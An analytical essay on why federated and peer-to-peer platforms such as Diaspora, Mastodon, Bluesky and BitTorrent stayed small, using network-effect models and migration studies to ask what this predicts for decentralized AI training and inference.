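# Why federated and peer-to-peer platforms stayed small, and what that predicts for decentralized AI

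## What was decentralized, and what counts as failure

A decentralized service is run jointly by many independent parties, so no single company owns all the machines or sets all the rules. Email works this way, but Facebook, YouTube and most chatbots are each controlled by one firm that owns the servers, holds the accounts and decides what the software does. Since the late 1990s, programmers have built decentralized replacements for company-run music libraries, social networks, cloud storage and rented computing. One or two of them drew tens of millions of people, but most stayed small, were sold or shut down.

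Since about 2024, volunteers, start-ups and blockchain projects have made a similar effort to decentralize AI by training language models on computers scattered across the internet. They hope that powerful AI need not belong to a handful of companies. The history of the older platforms is a reason to expect these projects to stay small only if what kept those platforms small also applies to AI.

### Who owns the machines, who can join, who changes the rules

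A **federated** system consists of many independent servers that exchange messages through a shared protocol, a published set of rules for how machines communicate. Each server is called an **instance**, or a pod on Diaspora, a social network that four New York University students started in 2010. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (Jeong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens to a post on Mastodon, a federated network resembling Twitter. The user's home instance saves the post and sends copies to the instances where the user's followers have accounts. Those instances may keep their copies, but the home instance holds the authoritative one.

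The people who run instances in a federation own the machines, and most of them are volunteers. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes how a flaw in PHP, a programming language common on web servers, forced administrators to make urgent repairs in October 2026, and some instances went offline for a while. To join, a user only needs to find an administrator who will accept them. Anyone can also start an instance, but other instances can block it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Decentralized Logic* reports that most instances blocked the far-right network Gab when it moved to Mastodon's software. Gab kept operating, with few connections to other instances.

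Each administrator sets the rules for their own server. The World Wide Web Consortium, a membership body, maintains the protocol, ActivityPub. Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, February 2026* (2026) announced that Mastodon's company had joined the consortium in early 2026. The developers of the most popular software decide what most users see. Nobody controls all of this, and Hof argued in the report for November 2026 that this is why European rules written for single-company platforms fit a federation badly.

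In a **peer-to-peer** system, users' machines serve one another directly. Ownership is about as spread out as it can be, and anyone can join by installing the program. The hard part is finding files. Napster, the music-sharing program of 1999, used a central index. Songs travelled from user to user, but the list of who had which song was stored on the company's computers. Later systems divided the index among the participants' machines. Files can also become unavailable when the only machines that hold them are switched off. The rules are built into the program, so a user who dislikes a change can keep the old version or switch to a rival program. Moderation is mostly a matter of one user blocking another.

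Blockchain-coordinated systems add a blockchain, a ledger that many machines copy and extend by an agreed procedure, so that strangers can settle accounts without a bank. Filecoin and Golem each use one to run a **compute market**, where strangers rent out their own storage or processors. Entry is usually **permissionless**, meaning that anyone who meets published technical requirements can join without a person's approval. Many networks do require a **stake**, which is tokens locked up in the network. A stake gives its holder a share of rewards and voting weight, so large holders have a large say in rule changes. Part of the reward often consists of **emissions**, new tokens created by the network, so providers can earn something before there are any customers.

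Writing to the ledger is slow and expensive. Jeong and colleagues note that blockchain social networks often keep pictures and video elsewhere for this reason. The same constraint applies to AI, where a single model can fill many gigabytes. The ledger can record who did what and who gets paid, but the computing happens elsewhere.

Actual systems don't fit neatly into these categories. Bluesky, another Twitter-like network, lets independent hosts store people's accounts, and Jeong and colleagues class it as a hybrid. Yet nearly all newcomers pick the company's own servers. Of the 138,076 accounts opened in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, only 4,357, or about 3 percent, went to an independent host, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week, Nov 9* (2026).

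### Seven cases and four outcomes

The table covers three social networks, two file-sharing systems and two compute markets. Mastodon's numbers come from FediDB's *Fediverse Software*, a running tally of federated servers. Bluesky's come from the analytics firm Similarweb, through a TechCrunch report that Slashdot reproduces in *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*.

| System | Launch | Service to replace | Present status |
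|---|---|---|---|
| Diaspora | 2010 | Facebook | Niche: about 4,200 monthly users on 54 pods (March 2025) |
| Mastodon | 2016 | Twitter | Niche: 672,000 monthly users on 8,699 instances (October 2026) |
| Bluesky | 2023, by invitation | Twitter | Niche: 10.4 million monthly users of its mobile app (June 2026) |
| Napster | 1999 | Buying recorded music | Closed in 2001; only the name survives |
| BitTorrent | 2001 | Downloads from one central server | Niche: survives as a protocol that many programs share |
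| Filecoin | 2020 | Company-run cloud storage | Niche: a small storage market |
| Golem | 2018 | Company-run cloud computing | Niche: a small market for processors |

Monthly users are a better measure than accounts, because people who lose interest seldom delete their accounts. Bluesky's account total kept growing while its monthly audience shrank. In early December 2026, bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics* counted 48.0 million accounts, with about 23,000 added each day and 1.43 million active in a day. The app's monthly audience had fallen from an average of 22.1 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026.

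The incumbent's size is uncertain too. Similarweb puts X, formerly Twitter, at around 302 million monthly app users in June 2026, while its owner claims 550 million. Pixel Envy's *X’s Advertising Business Continues to Tank* reports both figures without confirming either. X still has about 29 times Bluesky's app audience by the lower figure.

A decentralized system can end in four ways. It can displace the incumbent, as internet email displaced the closed mail services of the 1980s. None of the seven has done so. It can survive as a niche, as most of the seven have. A company can absorb it, as when SoundCloud acquired Nina Protocol, a blockchain-based music shop, in July 2026 and the shop shut. Or it can close, as Napster did in July 2001 under a court order. Only Napster's trademark survived, and it has passed from buyer to buyer since. Rolling Stone India's *Napster Is Doing AI Music Now*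 (2026) reports that the latest owner launched an AI music app under the name in January 2026, three weeks after shutting a streaming service also called Napster.

Survival as a niche is hard to classify as success or failure, as Diaspora shows when judged by its founders' own standards. One of them, Raphael Sofaer, said the project aimed to destroy the idea that a single network can be totally dominant. By that standard it failed. The founders also promised that no big corporation would ever control Diaspora, and they have kept that promise. When diaspora* (2024) announced the first major release in almost seven years, it credited 50 contributors, all working in their spare time.

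Mastodon's users are split along the same line. The platform is still being developed, and Mastodon (2026) released version 5.0 around its tenth birthday, after six months of work. But among the reactions that Tsai (2026) collects in *Mastodon 5*, Matt Birchler finds the slow decline in active users hard to look at, because so many people tried the network and so few stayed, while Jeff Johnson is not sure he wants it to grow. King (2025), in *There is One Fediverse. There are a Million Fediverses*, goes further and does not aim to attract celebrities and their followings. King cares that people, especially in developing countries, can build platforms in their own languages, free from corporate control. I think King has a point, because the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that decentralized platforms largely serve people whom the dominant ones suit badly, often because of bans, and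 those people benefit from having a network even if it stays small.

The choice of standard matters more for AI than it did for microblogging. A small network with a modest model is enough to give people AI that no company can monitor or withdraw, but it does very little to keep a few companies from controlling the most capable AI. For that, the network would have to come close to the **frontier**, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the amount of computing used to train them. It is easy to argue for decentralized AI as a way to prevent that control and then count a small network as a success.

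### Training, running and governing a model

A language model consists of a very long list of learned numbers, called **weights**, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next fragment of a word in a text. Training starts from random weights. The computer predicts how a passage continues, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and calculates how the error would change if each weight rose a little. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient. The computer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process on new text. Engineers measure training computation in **FLOP**, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest runs take well over 10²⁵ of them.

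A single chip would need lifetimes for that, so thousands share the work. In the simplest arrangement every chip holds a copy of the weights and reads different text. *N* chips then produce *N* different gradients, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, and before anyone takes the next step they average them:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

Here *w* is the weights and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. This exchange is called synchronization. In ordinary training it happens at every step, and each message is as large as the model. A model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data center can send that in 0.4 seconds, while a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second needs about 27 minutes.

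One way around this is to synchronize less often. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a **pseudo-gradient**, which is the change in its copy since the last synchronization. The participants then average these changes. Decentralized training means producing one common set of weights on machines that have different owners and are joined by ordinary internet connections.

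Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is far lighter work than training it because the weights no longer change. The machine reads a question, computes the next word fragment, appends it and repeats. Each person's question can be processed independently, and a model that fits in one computer's memory can run on that computer alone. Decentralized inference can mean a person at home using an **open-weight model**, one whose weights anyone can download and run. It can also mean a compute market in which strangers are paid to answer questions by running models on their machines, or a group of peers who each hold a slice of a model too big for any one of their computers.

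Governing a model means deciding which texts go into training, what the model refuses, who may use it, when a new version replaces the old, and whether anybody can withdraw it. In a company, management makes these decisions. A decentralized project might leave them to votes weighted by stake, or to an association. It might also have no collective procedure, because everyone who holds the weights can alter their own copy. In that case, nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

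Each of the three parts can be decentralized without the others. A company can train a model in its own data center and publish the weights, which decentralizes running the model but not training it. A training run can use processors lent by strangers on three continents while one start-up makes every design decision. So a claim that "decentralized AI" will or won't work is too vague to test unless it specifies which part is decentralized.

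### What seven cases can show

The older systems may have stayed small for several reasons. One is the **network effect**: a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join it. Where the effect is strong, there may be a **critical mass**, a share of users above which a network grows by itself and below which it shrinks. **Multi-homing**, or using several competing services at once, makes this less of a barrier to newcomers, because people can join a new service without leaving the established one. Another possible reason is **free riding**, using a shared resource without contributing to it. The other candidates are inconvenience, token subsidies, lack of capital, gradual concentration of control, and the law.

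Seven cases are a thin basis for choosing among these. If a third of all decentralized projects displaced their incumbents, a random sample of seven would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time, since (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06. These seven were not chosen at random. They are famous disappointments, picked with their outcomes already known, so we cannot use them to estimate how often decentralized projects fail. They are also closer to three independent cases than seven, because Diaspora, Mastodon and Bluesky ran into much the same obstacle, Napster and BitTorrent shared a legal predicament, and Filecoin and Golem share a business model.

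The list also leaves out the centralized services that failed. Google+, the social network that Google launched against Facebook, had 40 million users in 2011, when Diaspora had 180,000. It had money, engineers and a single owner, but Google closed it to consumers in 2019. Whatever kept people on Facebook also defeated one of the richest companies in the world, so decentralization cannot be the whole reason Diaspora stayed small, and may not be the main one.

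A precedent is therefore useful only to the extent that its cause is also present in the new case. A court could stop Napster because one company kept the index. That precedent applies to a website that offers a model to the public, which has a comparable weak point, but hardly applies to a copy of the weights on a private disk. Diaspora's lack of users mattered because people go to a social network for the people they know. Someone who asks a model to fix a spreadsheet gets the same answer whether or not any friends use it, though AI services may still become more attractive as they gain users.

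## Network effects: why users stayed on Facebook and Twitter, and whether AI has the same pull

People join a social network for the people already on it, and can find it hard to leave while those people stay. Jeffrey Rohlfs of Bell Laboratories analyzed this dependence on other users in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974). A video telephone, for example, was useless to anyone whose contacts did not own one. Rohlfs looked for "equilibrium user sets", groups in which everyone inside is content to have joined and everyone outside prefers to stay out. The same service at the same price usually has several of these sets, some very small and some very large, and which one it reaches depends partly on who uses it at the start.

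Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro added expectations and rivalry in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). In their model, people choose between networks based on how big they expect each to become. If enough people expect a network to stay empty, it will, even if it is good.

### The arithmetic of critical mass

Suppose a person values a network at *v* × *n*. Here *n* is the share of the population that has joined, and *v* is how much this person cares about being in touch, which runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. Joining costs *p*, counting effort as well as money. People join if *v* × *n* is at least *p*, which means that their *v* must be at least *p*/*n*. The share of people who clear that bar is 1 − *p*/*n*, and the network stops changing when this equals the share already on it:

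*n* = 1 − *p*/*n*, which rearranges to *n*(1 − *n*) = *p*

For most values of *p*, this has two solutions. The lower is the critical mass, and the upper is the size at which the network settles.

| Cost of joining (*p*) | Critical mass | Stable size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.21 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 0.25 | None | Nobody joins |

If *p* = 0.16 and 25 percent of people start on the network, 36 percent find it worth joining. That share then rises to 56 percent, then 71, and gradually to 80. If only 19 percent start on the network, 16 percent find it worth staying, and after that nobody does. An empty network is also an equilibrium for any *p* above zero, because no one wants to be the only member.

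Inconvenience and network effects make each other worse. If inconvenience rises from 0.16 to 0.21, an established network shrinks from 80 percent to 70 percent, which its owner would survive, but a newcomer with 25 percent collapses instead of growing.

The model treats all other users as equally valuable, but most people care about only a few dozen. For them, *n* is closer to the share of their own circle that has joined, so a network can reach critical mass within a small group even if nobody else joins. Facebook began this way, at one university after another. The cost *p* also depends on whether joining means leaving another network. It is high for someone who has to give up an old audience and low for someone who can keep both accounts. At *p* = 0.01, a new network needs only 1 percent of the population to reach critical mass.

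Katz and Shapiro's work on compatibility applies to federated networks. When two networks exchange messages, members of each get the benefit of both, so users of even the smallest Mastodon instance can reach everyone on all the others. But they can't reach people on networks that don't support Mastodon's protocol. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility and firms with small ones tend to want it. Facebook and Twitter's treatment of their challengers fits this pattern.

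### Diaspora's users could not bring their friends

Diaspora's four founders asked for $10,000 on Kickstarter on 24 April 2010 and raised it in 12 days. By the end of the campaign, more than 6,000 people had given over $200,000. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg was one of them, and he called the project a cool idea. A preview of the code in September had security holes, and the first pod, or server, opened in November to invited users only.

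To counter the network effect, Diaspora's original design called for importing a user's posts from Facebook and Twitter. This was sensible because it would let people try Diaspora without cutting themselves off from their friends, then drop the older services once enough of those friends had joined. In 2016 the developers were still discussing how to build the import.

Diaspora users had to persuade their friends to join. Sean Tilley, the project's community manager from 2011 to 2013, recalls in We Distribute's *Planting a Seed* (2015) that most couldn't, so they talked to strangers with similar interests. In early 2012 the developers also noticed that users mostly dealt with people around the world whom they had never met, and discussed ideas and causes more than daily life. The team began to redesign the site around longer conversations, which suited its existing users but meant giving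 up on replacing Facebook.

The money ran out as well. A 2012 essay in Shareable recounts that Diaspora was $238 in debt by July 2011, a year after raising 20 times its goal. One founder, Ilya Zhitomirskiy, died that November, and development slowed to a crawl. The rest of the team joined the start-up program Y Combinator in 2012 and turned to a new product, Makr.io, which became a site for making memes. On 27 August 2012 the founders handed Diaspora to its volunteers. The main pod had required an invitation until about a week earlier, according to *Diaspora slowly becoming a community-run project, but is it too late?*

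Shareable's essay attributes Diaspora's failure to grow mostly to the network effect. It argues that people annoyed by Facebook were too small a group to make a lively network, and that App.net, a centralized, subscription-funded rival to Twitter, faced the same problem. The project's own anniversary post, diaspora* (2013), lists other troubles: technical problems that nobody had solved before, difficulty raising funds and the founder's death. Late, unfinished, invitation-only software would have struggled in any market. But bad software alone can't easily explain Tilley's observation that people who liked Diaspora enough to stay still could not get their friends to move there.

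### Twitter to Mastodon: two accounts, then one

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 gave Mastodon a much better chance than Diaspora ever had. Mastodon's software was six years old and worked, and many people wanted to leave Twitter at the same time.

Zia, He and colleagues (2023), in *Flocking to Mastodon*, searched Twitter for people who mentioned a Mastodon address in the four weeks around Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. They matched 136,009 Twitter users to Mastodon accounts and collected their posts for October and November 2022. Only 2.26 percent had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts. The users posted steadily more on Mastodon but did not post less on Twitter.

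For a tenth of these users, the researchers also checked whom they followed. On average, 5.99 percent of the people a migrant followed on Twitter had moved to Mastodon by the end of the study, and fewer than half of those had moved before the migrant did. If *n* is the share of a user's own circle already on the network, it was well under 6 percent when the average migrant arrived. The real figure was probably somewhat higher, since the method misses anyone who joined Mastodon without mentioning it on Twitter. The median migrant had 744 followers on Twitter and 38 on Mastodon, though the Twitter accounts were more than eleven years old and the Mastodon accounts about five weeks old.

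Friends also influenced which instance people chose. About 4 percent of the migrants switched instances. Of the people they followed who had also joined Mastodon, 47 percent were at some point on the new instance and only 11 percent on the old one.

Some users tried to avoid choosing between the networks by using programs that copied each post from one to the other. Use of these cross-posters rose more than tenfold after the purchase. It dropped in late November, probably because Twitter had cut off the access the programs relied on. Katz and Shapiro would have predicted such a move from the larger network.

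*Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) found the same overlap with a different design. It identified 19,919 people who advertised a Mastodon account on their Twitter profile, and compared the tweets of about 2,000 of them in the month before and the month after they joined Mastodon. In the later month 99.14 percent still tweeted, slightly more than before, and the average number of tweets fell by 5.38 percent, from 478 to 452. These people had moved together, and most of the communities identified on Mastodon drew over 70 percent of their members from a single Twitter community. Even so, they left many ties behind, as the average number of connections within the group fell from 15.2 to 9.2 among those who joined in the main wave.

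A month is too short to tell whether people who join a new platform will stay. Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024), in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, followed 7,542 academics for a year. All had put their names on public lists of scholars on Mastodon, so they were about as motivated and organized as a migrating group can be. In November 2022, 7,505 of them posted on Mastodon, but in October 2023 only 2,398 (32 percent) did.

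The researchers matched 3,131 of these academics to Twitter accounts, and 79.72 percent of those were still posting there after 1 November 2023. About 40 percent of the matched group kept up both accounts over a long period, and only 7.44 percent stayed on Mastodon and abandoned or locked their Twitter account.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether Mastodon kept its users. *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon* (2023) reports that more users shifted their attention back to Twitter than to Mastodon. But *User Migration across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (2023), which covers the eight weeks after Meta launched its Twitter rival Threads, found that migrants were more active on Twitter than on any alternative except Mastodon. Di Cursi, Passarella and colleagues (2024), in *A Herd of Young Mastodonts*, found that activity held up through 2023 among some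 2,000 Mastodon users. They built that sample by starting with one very active user and following links to active contacts, which tends to leave out people who quit. Together, the results suggest that Mastodon kept a committed core and lost most of its other users.

### Why field-specific servers kept more academics

Wang and colleagues also found that academics on an instance devoted to a field or topic had a 16 percent lower risk of becoming inactive at any given time than those on a general-purpose one. Information security researchers, for example, had mostly gathered on one instance, infosec.exchange, and 40.9 percent of them remained active for more than 329 days, compared with about a quarter of all the academics.

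Local critical mass would explain this. Mastodon shows each user a timeline of everything posted on their own instance, so a security researcher who joined infosec.exchange saw posts from many colleagues on the first day, without having to find them one by one. This was true even though Mastodon as a whole was tiny. Consistent with this explanation, academics who started with more Mastodon followers were less likely to drop out, and those with large Twitter followings were more likely to.

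Self-selection would also explain why academics on specialist instances stayed longer, since the keenest may have sought out those instances and would have stayed whichever instance they joined. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data can't rule it out. People who talked to users on many different instances in their first month also stayed longer, so a specialist instance seems to have worked best as a base within a larger network.

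### Twitter to Bluesky: easy to join, harder to keep

If people need to see a large share of their friends move before they follow, migrations should be rare and sudden. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 276,431 academics with Twitter accounts, matched against 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18 percent of them had joined Bluesky, ranging from 13 percent in medicine to 31 percent in the arts and humanities.

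Friends often join a platform at the same time simply because they are alike and read the same news. To separate this similarity from the influence of friends, the researchers used a court order that blocked X (formerly Twitter) in Brazil on 30 August 2024. About 7 percent of the Brazilian academics joined Bluesky within 30 days, compared with 0.37 percent across the whole network. The ban did not apply to academics outside Brazil, but those who followed four or more Brazilians became over 7 percent more likely to join than those who followed none. Two-thirds of that increase came in the first week.

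A second test compared pairs of similar users, only one of whom had just seen a contact leave. Seeing a contact leave roughly doubled a user's chance of joining Bluesky the next day, but the effect was gone within a week. Among people who joined after a contact did, the researchers attribute 56 percent of the moves to the contact's influence and 44 percent to similarity between the two people.

They then trained a program on simulated migrations to sort the real moves by cause. It classed 63.6 percent as simple contagion, in which each friend who moves separately raises a person's odds of moving, and 31.8 percent as reactions to outside events such as the US election. Only 3.6 percent looked like complex contagion, in which people wait for several friends to go first. Quelle and colleagues attribute this to multi-homing, since people could try Bluesky without leaving X and so didn't have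 to coordinate. By early 2025, only 18.6 percent of those who joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, and the joiners were less likely than other academics to have gone silent on X.

The result corrects the simple story about lock-in, but it concerns opening an account, which takes a few minutes and corresponds to a *p* near zero. Checking a second feed every day takes far more effort, and there the network effect returns. Academics who found more of their old contacts on their first day stayed longer. Each extra 10 percentage points was associated with 12.6 percent more active days, though keener users may simply have searched harder. Heavy Twitter users were the most likely to join Bluesky, while in Wang and colleagues' data the academics with large Twitter audiences gave up on Mastodon sooner. Both findings would make sense if people with a lot to lose open a second account early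 as a backup and then keep posting where their audience is.

Bluesky's later history also fits the pattern that joining a new platform is easier than staying on it. It grew from 3 million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). *The Rise of Bluesky* (Seckin, Silva and colleagues, 2025) traces this growth to bursts after particular events. Brazil's ban on X brought nearly half a million new accounts, but X returned there on 8 October 2024, and most of those users probably went back to it. After the US election, about 15 percent of all accounts were active on a given day, and the paper concludes that Bluesky had reached a stable, active user base.

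That now looks premature. The 1.43 million accounts active in a day in early December 2026 are 3 percent of the total. The two counts may define activity differently, but that would hardly explain a fivefold gap. In the model, a network shrinks without any new shock if it is below its critical mass or if a burst of sign-ups has pushed it above its stable size. Waning anger at X could also produce such a decline, so the decline doesn't prove that users had too few friends there.

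### Threads shows what a borrowed network can do

Mastodon had 672,000 monthly users in October 2026, about a quarter of its peak of 2.7 million, which comes from a different count. Bluesky's mobile app had 10.4 million monthly users in June 2026, down 27.2 percent from a year earlier, and around 3 million daily users in July. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky's Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) reports these Bluesky estimates but warns that outside firms can only guess at such numbers. It adds that even with three times as many users, Bluesky would be an order of magnitude behind X and Threads. In the week of 9 to 15 November, bskycheck counted 2.74 million active Bluesky accounts, of which 1.29 million posted.

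Threads reached half a billion monthly users in June 2026 (Bell 2026, *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users*). In October Zuckerberg told investors that it had passed X, though Meta published no number to support this (Ehsan 2026, *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X*).

Threads, which Meta owns, overcame Twitter's network effect in about three years. People sign in with an Instagram account and can follow the same people there, so they start with part of their circle in place. *Reputation Transfer in the Twitter Diaspora* (2024) looked for a set of X users on three other networks and found 7,740 on Threads, 1,019 on Mastodon and 380 on Truth Social. People with many followers on X tended to have many on Threads as well (a correlation of 0.70), but there was no such link on Mastodon or Truth Social. Meta's apps together average 3.64 billion users a day, according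 to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, which is far more than any volunteer federation could start with.

### A chatbot works without one's friends

A chatbot's answers don't depend on who else uses it, so its value to each person in the model is just *v*. People join if *v* is at least *p*, and the share who join is 1 − *p*. When *p* = 0.16, 84 percent join, the service needs no critical mass, and there is no equilibrium in which nobody joins.

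Using several AI services at once (multi-homing) is also easier than using several social networks. A person can put the same question to two chatbots and keep the better answer, whereas posting on two networks means maintaining two audiences. Switching between models is nearly as easy for software developers, because many model providers and common programs for running open-weight models at home accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular. Developers may need to change only a web address, an access key and a model name, although instructions tuned to one model may work less well with another.

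Against this stand four advantages that big AI companies do have. They work differently, and only two of them are network effects.

*Usage data* comes closest to a classic network effect. People rate answers, rephrase questions that went wrong, and accept or reject suggested code. A company can train on these signals, which improves the product for everyone and attracts more users. Suppose half of a chatbot's value comes from the model as it stands and half grows with the number of users. The value is then *v* × (1 + *n*)/2, and the equilibrium condition becomes (1 − *n*)(1 + *n*)/2 = *p*. At *p* = 0.16, the only solution is about 82 percent adoption. Even if everyone expected the service to stay empty, 68 percent would join, so a moderate data effect doesn't recreate Diaspora's trap.

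User data can still give the leader a better product, and people who use only one chatbot will tend to pick the better one. But the advantage seems modest, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, although most of their makers see far less user traffic than OpenAI does. Developers can also train models without user data, on problems that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Still, a decentralized network that promises that nobody can read users' conversations gives up data that its competitors learn from.

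Saved history also discourages people from leaving. A chatbot with a record of someone's projects and preferences is more useful to that person than one without it. This switching cost grows with a person's own use, regardless of who else has joined. A chat history is easier to move than a Twitter following because it is text that belongs to one person, and another model can read it if the service allows an export. A list of followers is useful elsewhere only if those people move too.

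Developer tools produce what Katz and Shapiro called an indirect network effect. Programmers write extensions for the model with the most users, and users prefer the model with the most extensions. This effect helped Windows against its rivals. It should be weaker where a tool can call any of several models in the same format, and stronger where a company keeps its own connections to email, calendars and payments closed. If personal agents start arranging things with one another over channels that only one company's agents can use, AI would gain a direct network effect much like Facebook's.

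*Default placement* means that the assistant is already in the phone, the browser or the office software. Its power comes from a product that people already use, as with Threads. Early sign-ups for Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, suggest that placement has limits. Veiga reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by late October, after the launch in August 2026. That is fast for a new product but a small part of Meta's audience, though two months is very little time to judge by.

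### What Gemini's growth can and cannot show

Google's Gemini app has grown despite ChatGPT's head start, which suggests that chatbots don't tip towards one winner as social networks do. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, as Tech.eu reported in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI put its weekly users across all products at 1.2 billion. Gemini started later and went from 650 million monthly users to over 1 billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

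The second service added about 350 million users while the first also grew by hundreds of millions. Bluesky never grew similarly alongside X. Comparing the monthly and weekly counts can't establish which service is ahead or by how much, because a monthly count includes people who come once and a weekly count misses some of them.

We can't tell from Gemini's growth whether chatbots have a network effect, because Google may have been big enough to overcome one. Threads also gained hundreds of millions of users beside an established rival, in a market where the network effect is strong. Meta could put Threads in front of an enormous existing audience, and Google could do the same for Gemini through Android phones, the Chrome browser and its search engine.

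The totals also don't separate the effect of improvements in Gemini's models from that of growth in the whole market, and many of Gemini's users may never have had a chatbot before. Others probably use both services, which would suggest that multi-homing is easy, but neither company's total shows how many. Better evidence would come from a service that grew large without default placement, or from a trial that gave some phone buyers a choice of assistant and others a preset one. Gemini's growth can't show whether an entrant without a famous parent company could succeed, which is the question that matters for a decentralized project.

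### Where decentralized AI still needs a crowd

The network effects that held back Diaspora and Mastodon hardly affect a person who runs an open-weight model at home. A small community can keep using a model for years, as information security researchers kept using their Mastodon instance, and its members depend less on one another than the researchers did.

Training is different because a single volunteer with one graphics card cannot produce a competitive model, so contributing is worthwhile only if many others contribute to the same run. Like Rohlfs's telephone subscribers, each potential contributor would join if enough others did, but people won't join a run they expect to fail. To solve this problem for telephones, Rohlfs considered subsidizing the earliest subscribers until the network was worth joining without the subsidy. Paying contributors in newly created tokens is a version of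 the same idea.

Because the network effect is weak for services that answer questions, a decentralized newcomer can gain and lose users quickly, since they have no audience to leave behind when they switch. Mastodon's remaining users put up with its flaws partly because their friends and colleagues are there. Chatbot users don't have that tie, so if a decentralized chatbot is slower or harder to set up than the one already on their phones, they have little reason to stay.

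## Convenience and free riding: from file sharing to running AI at home

Millions of people joined file-sharing networks, where they could get a song from any stranger who had the file and, unlike Diaspora users, didn't need their friends to join. But these networks gave people little reason to supply files, and they later had to compete with paid services that were easier to use. Networks in which people run AI models for one another face both problems.

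### How Gnutella searched, and who answered

Gnutella, released in March 2000, had no central index like Napster's. A new user's program contacted a known machine, learned the addresses of others from it, and kept a few connections open (four in the first version). To search, it sent the query to those four neighbors. Each neighbor checked its own shared files, replied if it found a match, and forwarded the query to its three other neighbors. Every query carried a counter that each machine lowered by one, and machines stopped forwarding the query when the counter reached zero. Replies travelled back along the same path, and the searcher downloaded the file directly from a machine that had it.

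With the counter set to five, a query could reach at most 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 = 484 machines. It could not find files on any others, so each search covered a smaller share of the network as the network grew. A counter of seven would have extended the reach to 4,372 machines, but each machine would then have had to handle queries from nine times as many others, often over a telephone modem.

Gnutella also let people download without sharing anything. Two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory modified a Gnutella program to log the messages passing through it, and ran it for 24 hours on a weekend in August 2000. Machines on the network announced how many files they offered. Excluding machines with ambiguous addresses left 33,335, of which 66 percent shared no files. The top 1 percent, or 333 machines, offered 37 percent of all the files, and the top 20 percent offered 98 percent.

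Many of the shared files were no use to anyone. Of the 11,585 machines that did share files, 63 percent never answered a query during the recording, while the top 1 percent gave 47 percent of the answers. The busiest machine answered 3,436 queries while sharing only 695 files.

The log did not record who downloaded what, so some machines that shared nothing may not have downloaded anything either. Slow connections don't seem to explain the free riding, which was about as common among customers of fast internet providers as among those of slow ones. A simpler explanation is that sharing used up a person's upload capacity and brought nothing in return. Gnutella depended on a few hundred unpaid hosts, who were also the obvious targets for lawsuits.

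### BitTorrent traded uploads for downloads

BitTorrent's inventor made uploading a way to download faster. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) explains that a publisher puts a small file on an ordinary website. This file contains a digital fingerprint for each piece of the large file being shared and the address of a tracker, a server that keeps a list of current downloaders. When a user clicks the link, the program gets a random list of other downloaders from the tracker and connects to them.

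The pieces are typically a quarter of a megabyte each, so a 700-megabyte film has 2,800 of them. A newcomer fetches its first piece at random so that it soon has something to trade. After that, it requests the piece that the fewest of its neighbors hold, which keeps rare pieces from disappearing. It checks each piece against the fingerprint before offering it to others.

Uploading follows a form of tit-for-tat. A program normally uploads to four others at a time, and every ten seconds it chooses the neighbors that have been sending it data fastest. One neighbor gets data regardless of its own speed, and that place passes to another every 30 seconds. This gives newcomers a start and helps the program find faster partners. Someone who switches off uploading can still get data when given this rotating place, but will usually download slowly.

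Piatek, Isdal and colleagues showed in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* that a selfish user could still get faster downloads. Their program, BitTyrant, uploaded to each partner only as much as it took to get data back. For a user with a one-megabit upload connection, the median gain in download speed was 70 percent. People with fast connections had been giving away far more than they needed to, mostly because their software did so by default. When every user in a group ran BitTyrant, average performance could fall below that of ordinary BitTorrent. BitTorrent's performance therefore depended heavily on generous default settings as well as on incentives.

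### Why finished downloaders left

Tit-for-tat gives people no reason to keep uploading once they have the whole file. BitTorrent needs some of them to stay online as "seeds" and keep uploading, but few do. *The BitTorrent P2P File-Sharing System* (Pouwelse, Garbacki and colleagues) tracked 53,883 machines that downloaded a computer game between December 2003 and March 2004. The download took several days, but only 17 percent of the machines stayed online for more than an hour after finishing, 3.1 percent for more than ten hours, and 0.34 percent for more than 100 hours. The paper calls this a fundamental design flaw, because seeding slows people's own connections and brings them no benefit.

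In *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009) monitored 46,227 shared files and found that 38 percent became unavailable within a month. When the last seed (a user sharing a complete copy) left, the remaining downloaders could not assemble a full copy in 86 percent of cases. In simulations, people would have had to seed ten times as long on average to keep files available 99 percent of the time.

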